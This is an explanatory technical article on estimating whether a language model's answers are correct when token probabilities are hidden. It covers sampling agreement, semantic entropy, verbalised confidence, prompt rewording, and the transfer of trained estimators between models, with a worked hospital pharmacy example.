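# Confidence estimators that transfer between language models, and deferral to humans when token probabilities are unavailable

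## Judging an answer when the model's probabilities are hidden

A confidence estimator scores how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. People who rely on these models at work need one because wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones, and checking every answer by hand would use up the time the model saved. Engineers who run a model on their own machines can compute the score from the model's internal numbers. Customers of a commercial assistant usually receive little besides text, so they have to judge its answers without those numbers. One solution is to train an estimator on other models' answers that someone has marked right or wrong, then apply it unchanged to the commercial assistant.

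Suppose a hospital's doctors and nurses ask a closed assistant 300 questions a day about doses and drug interactions, and its pharmacists have time to recheck 60 of the answers. If they pick the 60 at random, they will catch, on average, a fifth of the errors. A useful score would tend to rank wrong answers lowest, so the pharmacists could recheck the 60 at the bottom. The hospital might also want an assurance that only a small, stated share of the 240 unchecked answers are wrong, which is harder to supply. An estimator may sort the answers well but still get the error rate badly wrong.

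### What the score is meant to estimate

The hospital wants to know the probability that a given answer to a given question is correct, written P(answer correct | question, answer). Once the hospital has settled who decides, say a senior pharmacist with the reference books, any single answer is either right or wrong, so the probability has to describe a class of cases. If an estimator gives many answers a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent of them should be correct. The score is answer-level, meaning one number for the whole answer rather than one for each word or claim.

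A language model also has a separate uncertainty about what to say next. This is P(answer | question), the probability that the model produces a particular wording when asked the question. If a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, the model might divide its probability between "4 g in 24 hours" and "eight 500 mg tablets a day". It is then unsure of the wording, though both answers state the same dose. The opposite case is more dangerous. If a guideline changed after the model's training ended, the model may give the old, now incorrect recommendation with near certainty.

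In practice, the answers a model gives higher probability tend to be correct more often, so its probabilities are useful evidence of correctness. But someone still has to check answers to find out how well the probabilities track correctness.

### Three levels of access

The interface determines how much of this evidence a user can collect. With black-box access, the user can only send prompts and read the replies. The user can still study the wording of the question and the answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a number (its verbalised confidence), ask the same question several times and compare the replies, or show the answer to a second model.

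Some interfaces also return token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities, usually called "logprobs". If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model's probability for the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Long answers get tiny products whatever their quality, so practitioners often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.71 here. Many interfaces can also list the most likely alternatives at each step, which could show a pharmacist that the model gave "50 mg" almost the same probability as "5 mg".

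Researchers with full access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can read the internal states the model computes while producing an answer and train a classifier on them. They can also see the probability of every token, not only the top few. Unlike customers of a hosted service, they can keep the same version of the model for as long as they like.

Access can also include control over how the software draws each token from the probabilities. The main control is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the software converts them to probabilities. Near zero, the model almost always writes its most likely token; higher values spread the choice more widely. Two other settings, `top_k` and `top_p`, exclude unlikely tokens by keeping either the K most likely ones or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. These settings matter to anyone who judges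 answers by asking the same question repeatedly, because ten replies at a low temperature will agree more than ten at a high one, even when the model and the question are the same.

### What the commercial interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI's current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before the answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of it they write. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, a request must omit logprobs, `temperature` and `top_p` unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so requests to them must always omit all three. Astra's release entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that the model supports neither logprobs nor custom values for `temperature` and `top_p`.

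GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept "none". The rule's wording implies that these models can return logprobs when reasoning is off, though OpenAI does not explicitly promise this in the guide. Even if they can, the exception is less useful than it seems, because Terra reasons at medium effort by default. A hospital that turned reasoning off to see the probabilities would get answers from a different mode of the model, and quite possibly worse ones.

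Customers also found gaps in logprob support in the previous generation of models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned logprobs, but that requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token ended in a server error. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another customer with reasoning off reported receiving an empty list instead of logprobs when a request forced the reply into a fixed format. OpenAI may have fixed these faults since, but they are a reason to test the exception before building on it.

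Anthropic documents no comparable exception for its Claude models. Software written for OpenAI's models can call Claude through an interface Anthropic provides, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists `logprobs` as "Always empty". For the company's own interface, Anthropic's *Create* lists three fields in a block of returned text: the text, its type and any citations.

Anthropic has also withdrawn the sampling controls, in stages. For the Claude 4.5 models of 2025, it told developers to set temperature or `top_p` but not both. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept neither `top_p` nor `top_k`, according to *Class*, a page in Anthropic's reference for Ruby programmers. Temperature was removed in Claude Opus 4.7, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. All three settings can produce an error on Claude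 Haiku 5.5, according to the 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Some older models keep these controls, and a note of 3 November implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature. But older models are eventually retired, and Anthropic has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November 2026.

Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025, but appears to have withdrawn them from newer models soon afterwards. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented logprobs as a way to see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main rivals. The evidence for the withdrawal deserves less weight because it comes from Google's developer forum, not its documentation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to the previews of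 Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, an unnamed respondent told J_Kvt that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failed request to the Gemini 3 previews had set a temperature of zero and had previously gone through, which suggests that those previews accepted this sampling control.

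So a customer who chooses the strongest model from OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026 has only text to work from, and the same is probably true of Google's Gemini 3 models. An upgrade can also remove a signal that a customer already depends on. One team used logprobs to indicate confidence in answers that a model drew from retrieved documents, but lost them when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, as a member wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. An estimator that needs only text would have kept running after the move, though its estimates might not have stayed accurate.

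### Source models and target models

A source model is a model whose answers are used to train the estimator. The training data are questions, the source model's answers, and a label marking each answer correct or incorrect. The target model is the one whose answers the trained estimator judges. In zero-shot transfer, the estimator judges the target model's answers without any training on labelled answers from that model. The hospital would be doing this if it took an estimator that researchers had trained on openly available models and used it on its closed assistant before any pharmacist had labelled any of the assistant's answers.

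A transferred estimator can use only what the target model's interface exposes. One that takes token probabilities as input cannot run on GPT-6 Astra unless a second model supplies a substitute for them, even if researchers had the full weights of every source model when they built it. Nobody outside the company can set the target's sampling temperature either. An estimator trained on replies sampled at one temperature will still produce a score for such a target, but the score may mean something different.

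### Five measures on ten answers

Suppose a pharmacist has checked ten of the assistant's answers, which an estimator had scored beforehand. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The last column, which is used later, shows each score after multiplying it by 0.1 and adding 0.9.

| Answer | Score | Pharmacist's verdict | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | correct | 0.996 |
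| B | 0.92 | correct | 0.992 |
| C | 0.88 | correct | 0.988 |
| D | 0.84 | wrong | 0.984 |
| E | 0.76 | correct | 0.976 |
| F | 0.68 | correct | 0.968 |
| G | 0.56 | wrong | 0.956 |
| H | 0.44 | correct | 0.944 |
| I | 0.30 | wrong | 0.930 |
| J | 0.16 | wrong | 0.916 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Three correct answers score above D, five above G, and all six above both I and J, so 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs are in the right order. AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect sorting would give 1. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since AUROC would have been 0.95 if the pharmacist had marked just D correct.

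At a given cut-off, coverage is the share of answers that the hospital accepts without review, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With a cut-off of 0.7, the hospital accepts A to E, so coverage is 0.5, and since D is wrong, risk is 1/5, or 0.20. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 adds F, which is correct, so coverage rises to 0.6 and risk falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. A stricter cut-off usually lowers risk, but it may not when a wrong answer ranks high in the list.

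AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is the accuracy on the answers kept, averaged over all shares of answers rejected. If the hospital keeps only the top one, two or three answers, accuracy is 1. It is 0.75 with four answers, 0.80 with five, and 0.60 with all ten. The average of the ten accuracy figures is 0.81. Random sorting would average 0.60 here, and perfect sorting 0.89.

These limits depend on the target model's accuracy, so an AUARC is hard to interpret without them. If the target model is right 90% of the time, random sorting averages an AUARC of 0.90, which is higher than perfect sorting can reach on the answers in the table. AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, so it is fairer for comparing one estimator across several target models.

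Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the numbers can be taken at face value. An estimator is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers with score p are correct. To measure the departure from this, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

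ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds A to G, with an average score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 5/7, or 0.71. The lower bin holds H, I and J, with an average score of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.33. The weighted gaps are 0.06 and 0.01, so ECE is 0.07. The result depends heavily on the choice of bins: with five bins of equal width, the ECE of the same answers is 0.16. Published ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same binning and samples of similar size.

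### Why good ranking does not guarantee meaningful numbers

The changed scores in the last column of the table run from 0.916 to 0.996, and the answers stand in the same order as before. AUROC is still 0.83. This holds for any change that preserves order. Let g be a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a larger score into a larger score. Then, for any two answers i and j,

g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ.

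AUROC depends on nothing except the outcomes of such comparisons between correct and wrong answers. Since g alters none of them, it cannot alter AUROC. AUARC stays the same too, and so does the risk at any fixed coverage, because keeping the top five answers means keeping the same five. (The function must be strictly increasing. Rounding every score to the nearest half, for instance, would create ties and could move all these figures.)

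ECE compares the scores with the observed accuracy. After the change, all ten answers fall into the top bin, whether the analyst uses two bins or five. Their average score is 0.965 and their accuracy is 0.60, so ECE rises to 0.365. Every answer also passes the hospital's cut-off of 0.7, so risk doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, although the estimator ranks the answers exactly as well as it did before.

Conversely, an estimator can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. If it gave all ten answers a score of 0.60, its ECE would be zero, since 60 per cent of them are correct. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would not help a pharmacist decide which answers to recheck.

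In zero-shot transfer, a high AUROC on a new target model is therefore useful to a hospital that rechecks a fixed number of answers each day, starting with the lowest scores. It does not show, for example, that answers scoring above 0.9 are right nine times in ten. To find that out, someone has to check a sample of the new model's answers.

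## Signals that can be read from answers alone

When a customer asks a model the same question several times, the replies tend to differ if the model spreads its probability over many answers, and to agree if one answer has nearly all the probability. Repeated sampling therefore gives a rough estimate of P(answer | question) without logprobs. The customer can compute this signal, and the others that come from text alone, without anyone marking answers right or wrong.

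### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model five times which country Normandy is in, and it replies "France" four times and "Denmark" once. The simplest measure of consistency compares each pair of replies word for word. Five replies make ten pairs, and six of them match ("France" with "France"), so the mean exact-match similarity is 0.6.

That figure describes the question as a whole, but the user usually wants to judge the one answer they were going to rely on. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) defines an exact-match rate, which is the share of the extra samples that match the original answer. The rate is 0.75 if the original answer was "France", since three of the other four replies match it, and zero if it was "Denmark". *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) calls a question-level figure "uncertainty" and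 an answer-level figure "confidence", and reports that confidence was the better guide to whether a particular answer was correct.

Exact matching becomes unreliable once answers are longer than a word or two. Lexical similarity allows partial matches, averaging the overlap in wording over all pairs of answers. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Another, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Both take little compute, but neither accounts for meaning. "4 g in 24 hours" and "eight 500 mg tablets a day" describe the same paracetamol dose but have a Jaccard similarity of zero, while "safe in pregnancy" and "not safe in pregnancy" score 0.75 despite contradicting each other.

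### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers compare the meanings of replies with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier can detect whether two replies make the same claim without having the facts needed to answer the question. Customers can run it on their own machines, using only the text of the closed assistant's replies.

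Two answers belong to the same semantic set if each entails the other. The test has to run in both directions because "northern France" entails "France", but not the reverse. In practice the rule is often looser. Lin and colleagues grouped two answers if a classifier gave entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions.

The Normandy replies form two semantic sets. The number of sets is itself a measure of uncertainty, but a crude one, since a split of three to two would also give two. Entropy takes the sizes of the sets into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of replies in each set, then

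H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.8 × ln 0.8) − (0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats.

Five identical replies have an entropy of zero, a three–two split has 0.67 nats, and five different answers have 1.61 nats, the maximum for five replies. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.69 for a four–one split.

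High entropy can also be a false alarm. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

### Agreement as a network

Sorting answers into sets forces a yes-or-no decision on pairs that partly agree, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" when the question asks which city Zeus was patron of. Lin and colleagues avoid this decision by treating the answers as points in a network and linking each pair with a weight between 0 and 1, for instance the average of the two entailment probabilities. In the Normandy example, we can set the weight to 1 between any two "France" answers, 0 between "France" and "Denmark", and 1 between each answer and itself.

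The degree of a reply is the sum of its weights. Each "France" has a degree of 4 and "Denmark" has a degree of 1, so dividing by the number of replies gives confidence scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The question-level score is the average of 1 minus the weight across the five-by-five table of weights. Eight cells have a weight of 0 and the rest have a weight of 1, so the score is 8/25, or 0.32.

The eigenvalue measure is a continuous count of meanings. Let W be the table of weights and D a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised graph Laplacian is

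L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of L, the measure is Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ). For the Normandy replies the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 2, the same as the number of semantic sets. If the classifier had instead given each "France"–"Denmark" pair a weight of 0.1, the sum would be 1.69, since the two meanings would no longer be wholly separate. In one of the paper's examples, ten replies to a question about Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, while ten replies about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death scored almost 6.

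Eccentricity is a reply's distance from the centre of the group, using coordinates from the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. A larger distance means less confidence. With two coordinates, each "France" is 0.22 from the centre and "Denmark" is 0.89.

Lin and colleagues tested these measures on 20 replies per question. When LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, answered general-knowledge questions, random sorting gave an AUARC of 0.61 and perfect sorting 0.87. Lexical similarity reached 0.80, and all three network measures reached about 0.85. Keeping only the half of the questions with the highest agreement raised accuracy from 62 per cent to around 90. The network measures fell further short of perfect sorting on a harder set of questions put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, scoring about 0.75 against 0.91. Which of the three measures was used mattered less than how two replies were compared.

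### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalised confidence needs only one reply. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to ask for it. The model can work through the question before giving an answer and a confidence score. The prompt can ask for two or more candidate answers with a probability for each. It can also add the option "None of the above" and require the probabilities to sum to 1. Or the model can express doubt in its own words, which the user converts to numbers, so that "I am not very sure" becomes, say, 0.3.

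A model's stated confidence may depend more on how it has learned to express confidence than on how often it is right. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the model reasoned first and then stated its confidence, it answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64. When it had to divide a total probability of 1 among candidate answers and "None of the above", ECE fell to 0.20, though accuracy barely changed.

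Users can combine stated confidence with repeated sampling by grouping answers that mean the same thing, averaging the stated confidence within each group, and choosing the group with the highest average. With five samples, expected calibration error (ECE) on the same model and questions fell to 0.08.

### Changing the prompt to test the answer

Agreement among replies means little if the model could not vary them. Lin and colleagues note that every measure of agreement becomes useless at a temperature of zero. Customers of the newest closed assistants can't set the temperature, but they can change the prompt.

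In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) change the passage that accompanies a question, or the question itself if there is no passage, in four ways that should not affect the correct answer.

- Back-translation puts the text into French and then back into English with machine translation. The new wording should expose an answer that depended on the original phrasing.
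- Reordering moves up to five sentences that contain names of people, places or organisations. It tests whether the answer depends on which name the model reads first or last.
- Repetition copies one such sentence several times, to see whether the extra mentions of a name pull the answer towards it.
- Stopword removal deletes common words such as "the" and "to" but keeps negatives. An answer that rests on the content of the passage should survive.

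One example is a passage about the Normans that mentions France, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, followed by the question of which country Normandy is in. The answer becomes "Iceland" after back-translation, "Denmark" after reordering and "Norway" after stopword removal. It is "France" when the sentence that names France is repeated.

A fifth check keeps the prompt unchanged and looks for contradictions within one reply. The software randomly splits the reply into two parts of at least a sentence each, and an NLI model estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The signal is the highest probability over several splits. This check can catch a reply that places Normandy in Denmark in one sentence and in Iceland in the next, but it can't be used on a one-sentence answer.

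These tests are fair only if the changes preserve the meaning of the prompt. On a set of questions with passages, Pedapati and colleagues found that the original prompt entailed more than 99 per cent of the changed ones, whichever change they made. This suggests that the changes rarely added content, but the check would not catch a changed prompt that had lost a detail, such as the patient's age in a question about a drug. Short questions also leave less to change, since a single sentence cannot be reordered in this way. Pedapati and colleagues then combine the signals with logistic regression, which does need marked answers.

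### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

Studies of single methods use different models, questions and settings, so their results are rarely comparable. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods under the same set-up. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini. Three of the four datasets asked for free-form answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA, and CoQA (questions within a conversation about a passage). The fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple choice. Wang and Zhang used 500 questions from each and set aside 50 more for tuning. For methods that needed repeated replies, they sampled five at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.1 judged whether the free-form answers were correct.

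The table gives averages over the four models and the three free-form datasets for ten of the methods.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning, one reply | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities over candidate answers, one reply | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Entropy over semantic sets | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Degree | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Eccentricity | 0.77 | 0.16 |
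| Agreement under reworded prompts (SPUQ) | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Probabilities over candidate answers, five replies | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

DiNCo and SteerConf combine the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers. DiNCo also asks for the model's confidence in rival answers and lowers the chosen answer's score if the rivals score highly too. SteerConf repeats the question with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident, and lowers the score if the answers or the stated confidence change.

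Asking for a stated probability with each of five replies takes no more requests than collecting five plain replies, and it raised AUROC about five points above what agreement alone could achieve. A customer who already pays for repeated answers should probably ask for the probabilities too. The ECE column is less informative for the agreement measures, because most of them do not produce probabilities and Wang and Zhang had to convert the scores first.

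No method was best across all datasets and models. SteerConf had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. Averaged over the free-form datasets, SteerConf was best for the two Qwen models, probabilities over candidate answers from five replies were best for DeepSeek-V3.2, and a simpler version of that method, without "None of the above", was best for GPT-5-mini. Methods built for a fixed list of options did better on the multiple-choice questions. One that makes the model argue for every option before scoring them all reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for entropy over semantic sets. A method that checks whether reasoning steps agree across replies scored 0.50, no better than chance.

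Calibration varied even more. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini with SteerConf was right 96 per cent of the time, yet its ECE was 0.44. Wang and Zhang suspect that the instruction to be as unconfident as possible lowered the model's stated confidence too far. Averaging stated confidence over five replies, instead of using a single reply, also raised ECE here, from 0.01 to 0.11. When a model is almost always right, a few stray replies can lower its confidence score more than they should.

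On GPT-5-mini, the test model closest to a commercial assistant, the methods that reword the question did relatively well. Across the three free-form datasets, SPUQ averaged 0.77 and another rewording method averaged 0.76, ahead of all nine measures that resample the unchanged question. This is some support for varying the prompt when the temperature can't be set. The lead is small, though, and the CoQA figure depends on only about 25 wrong answers because the model was about 95 per cent accurate on that dataset.

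Other comparisons also found that the best method depends on the task. Bouchard and Chauhan of CVS Health tested the scores in their open-source toolkit uqlm on six sets of 1,000 questions, with 15 extra replies to each question. They used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long out of date. NLI-based scores were generally the strongest of those that need only text, but the order of the rest changed between datasets. A measure based on numerical representations of whole sentences did well on school science questions but poorly on questions about obscure facts. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing 16 methods on 17 datasets, with newer open models and a wider range of tasks, including summarisation, coding and tool use. Verbalised confidence was especially variable. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing three or four methods on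 a few hundred of its own checked answers than from choosing the top method in a published table.

### How many samples to take

Lin and colleagues varied the number of replies sampled from LLaMA on TriviaQA and found that even three made selection much better than random. More replies usually helped, although the count of semantic sets did not improve as a measure. In Wang and Zhang's test on Qwen3-4B, AUROC for the agreement measures generally rose with the number of replies, while AUROC for verbalised confidence fluctuated without a steady gain.

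Statistically, each extra reply should add less information than the one before. If the model would say "France" 80 per cent of the time, the share of "France" has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with five replies and about 9 with 20. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many requests. The number of pairs to compare grows even faster, from 10 with five replies to 190 with 20. A hospital with 300 questions a day would have to pay for 1,500 replies at five per question and 6,000 at 20.

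### When every reply repeats the same error

Sampling more replies improves the customer's estimate of P(answer | question), but cannot reveal P(answer correct | question, answer). If a model learned a dosing guideline that has since changed, all five of its replies may give the old dose. They then form one semantic set, so entropy is zero, mean similarity is 1, and the wrong dose gets the highest possible confidence. This can happen even when the model is not completely certain, since a model that gives the old dose 95 per cent of the time will give it in all five replies 77 per cent of the time.

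The other signals may fail in the same way. Rewording the question helps if the error depends on the wording, but a model that learned the old dose from thousands of documents will probably give it however the question is worded. Checking for contradictions also misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, and the model may state high confidence in that answer for the same reason it keeps repeating it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss factual errors a model learned from its training data.

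The results above give only a rough idea of how often a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample. In Lin and colleagues' test, LLaMA got about a tenth of the questions wrong even in the half where its answers agreed most. Bouchard and Chauhan tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on a difficult set of factual questions. Keeping only answers that scored at least 0.6 on their best agreement measure raised accuracy from 28 to 63 per cent, but more than a third of the answers kept were still wrong. Both figures include errors on which the replies partly disagreed, so they do not show how many were unanimous, and newer models may differ. A pharmacist who rechecked only the answers with low agreement would miss every unanimous error. Catching those errors requires information from outside the model's replies, such as a reference book or a record of the kinds of question on which confident answers have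 turned out wrong.

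## Training an estimator on one model's answers and applying it to others

Agreement between replies, stability under rewording and stated confidence are separate signals, and none of them is the probability that an answer is correct. To estimate that probability from them, someone has to label a batch of answers right or wrong and fit a formula that weights the signals. APRICOT, a method from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, similarly trains a second model, using only a language model's input and output text. In 2024 Pedapati and colleagues, who devised the prompt changes described above, fitted an estimator to one model's answers and then used it, unchanged, to judge the answers of other models. This appears to be the first published test of zero-shot transfer for an estimator that reads only text. They published a revised version of their paper in *Transactions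 on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### Eleven signals, one probability

The method asks the unchanged question five times, takes five more replies under each of four prompt changes (back-translation, reordering, repetition and stopword removal), and checks a single reply for contradictions. This takes up to 25 requests per question, or 7,500 a day for a hospital that asks 300 questions daily. The method then counts the semantic sets in each batch of five replies and averages the ROUGE similarity between the replies. These ten numbers and the contradiction signal are the estimator's inputs, or features.

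Training also needs a label for every answer. The software compares the answer with the dataset's reference answer and marks it correct if the ROUGE score is above 0.3. Nobody has to read the answers, so labelling thousands of them takes little effort.

Logistic regression then turns the features into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing the weights and the constant that make the training labels most probable. An invented estimator might have b = −1, a weight of 4 on the similarity of the replies and a weight of −0.5 on the number of semantic sets. An answer with a similarity of 0.9 and one set then has z = 2.1, which gives a score of 0.89. An answer with a similarity of 0.4 and three sets has z = −0.9 and a score of 0.29.

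Pedapati and colleagues trained their confidence estimator on 1,000 labelled answers for each combination of model and dataset, and tested it on the remaining 6,800 to 9,600. The models were Meta's Llama-2-13b, Google's Flan-UL2, Mistral's Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4. Two of the question-answering datasets, SQuAD and CoQA, include a passage with each question. For the other two, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

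When an estimator was applied to the same model whose answers it was trained on, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. The estimator beat the best untrained signal in all 16 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.14. The untrained signals hardly improved when Pedapati and colleagues allowed them the same number of requests, so the extra requests do not explain this lead. With 250 training answers instead of 1,000, AUROC fell by 0.03 on average and by 0.07 at most. With three replies per batch instead of five, it fell by at most 0.03.

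### Results on other models

The paper's comparison makes transfer look better than it is. On TriviaQA, the estimator trained on Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on Mistral-7B, 0.91 on Flan-UL2 and 0.95 on GPT-4. The scores are higher on Flan-UL2 and GPT-4 because those models' answers are easier to sort into right and wrong. Estimators trained on those two models reached 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. It is fairer to compare a transferred estimator with one trained on the target model's own answers.

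The table applies that yardstick to GPT-4, the only closed model in the study. All figures are AUROCs.

| Dataset | Trained on Llama-2-13b | Trained on Flan-UL2 | Trained on Mistral-7B | Trained on GPT-4 | Best untrained signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| CoQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| NQ | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

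The three transferred estimators lose at most 0.03 in AUROC. Across all 48 pairings of source and target on the question-answering datasets, the average loss is about 0.02. The worst case is on CoQA, where the estimator trained on Llama-2-13b's answers has an AUROC of 0.79 when applied to Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.87 for Flan-UL2's own estimator.

In the same paper, estimators trained on only 250 labelled answers from GPT-4 itself reached 0.92, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.90 on the four datasets. An estimator trained on another model's answers therefore ranked GPT-4's answers about as well as these did.

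The last column of the table is less encouraging. On all four datasets, GPT-4's best untrained signal was its stated confidence, averaged over five requests. The transferred estimators improved on it by between 0 and 0.05, but needed about five times as many requests. On the three open models, the average gain over the best untrained signal was larger, about 0.06, but Llama-2-13b's estimator only equalled that signal on Flan-UL2's CoQA answers and fell 0.01 short of it on Mistral-7B's. The comparison slightly favours the untrained signals, since a customer with no labelled answers would not know in advance which was best.

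### Why the ranking carries over

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the order of the answers depends only on z. The constant b shifts every z equally, so it doesn't affect the order. If b in the invented estimator were −3 instead of −1, the scores of 0.89 and 0.29 would become 0.52 and 0.05, and the same answer would still rank first. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order either.

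What can go wrong, then, is the balance between the weights. Suppose two features both rise with the chance of being correct, and the analyst has scaled them to the same spread. Let ρ be the correlation between them. If the source model calls for weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and the target model for 1 to 3, the correlation between the two resulting scores is

(6 + 10ρ) ÷ (10 + 6ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.95, so the wrong weights give nearly the same ranking as the right ones. With unrelated features (ρ = 0), it is only 0.6. Measures of agreement should be well correlated, because a model that gives the same answer five times will often give it again after back-translation. The argument fails if a feature is associated with correct answers in one model and wrong answers in another.

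Pedapati and colleagues list up to four features with the largest weights for each estimator, so the estimators can be partly compared. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the similarity among replies to the unchanged question has the largest weight for all four models. On SQuAD, similarity after reordering has the largest weight for all four, and for Flan-UL2 no other feature has a weight above 0.0001. An estimator that uses only one feature ranks answers exactly as that feature does, whatever the size of its weight. The leading feature differs between models only on NQ, where it is similarity after back-translation for three models and the number of semantic sets after stopword removal for Flan-UL2.

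The list is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. It omits whether each weight is positive or negative, which is the main thing a reader would want to know. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's scale, so a similarity between 0 and 1 needs a larger weight than a count between 1 and 5 to have the same effect.

The list also doesn't predict where transfer will be poor. On CoQA, the estimators for Llama-2-13b and Flan-UL2 share their top three features in the same order, yet transfer between them has the largest loss. On NQ, Flan-UL2 has a different top feature from the other models, but transfers to and from it lose only 0.01 to 0.03. Perhaps Llama-2-13b's CoQA estimator learned something peculiar to that model's answers, since it beat the untrained signals by an unusually wide margin on them.

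The paper's tests on news summaries give better support to the idea of overlapping features. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the estimator for the summarisation model BART relied most on similarity after stopword removal, while the estimator for another model, Pegasus, relied most on similarity between replies to the unchanged prompt. BART's estimator had an AUROC of only 0.57 on BART's own summaries but 0.77 on those of Pegasus, the same as Pegasus's own estimator. Despite their different weights, the two estimators ranked the same summaries about equally well, and their performance depended much more on which model wrote the summaries than on which model the estimator was trained on.

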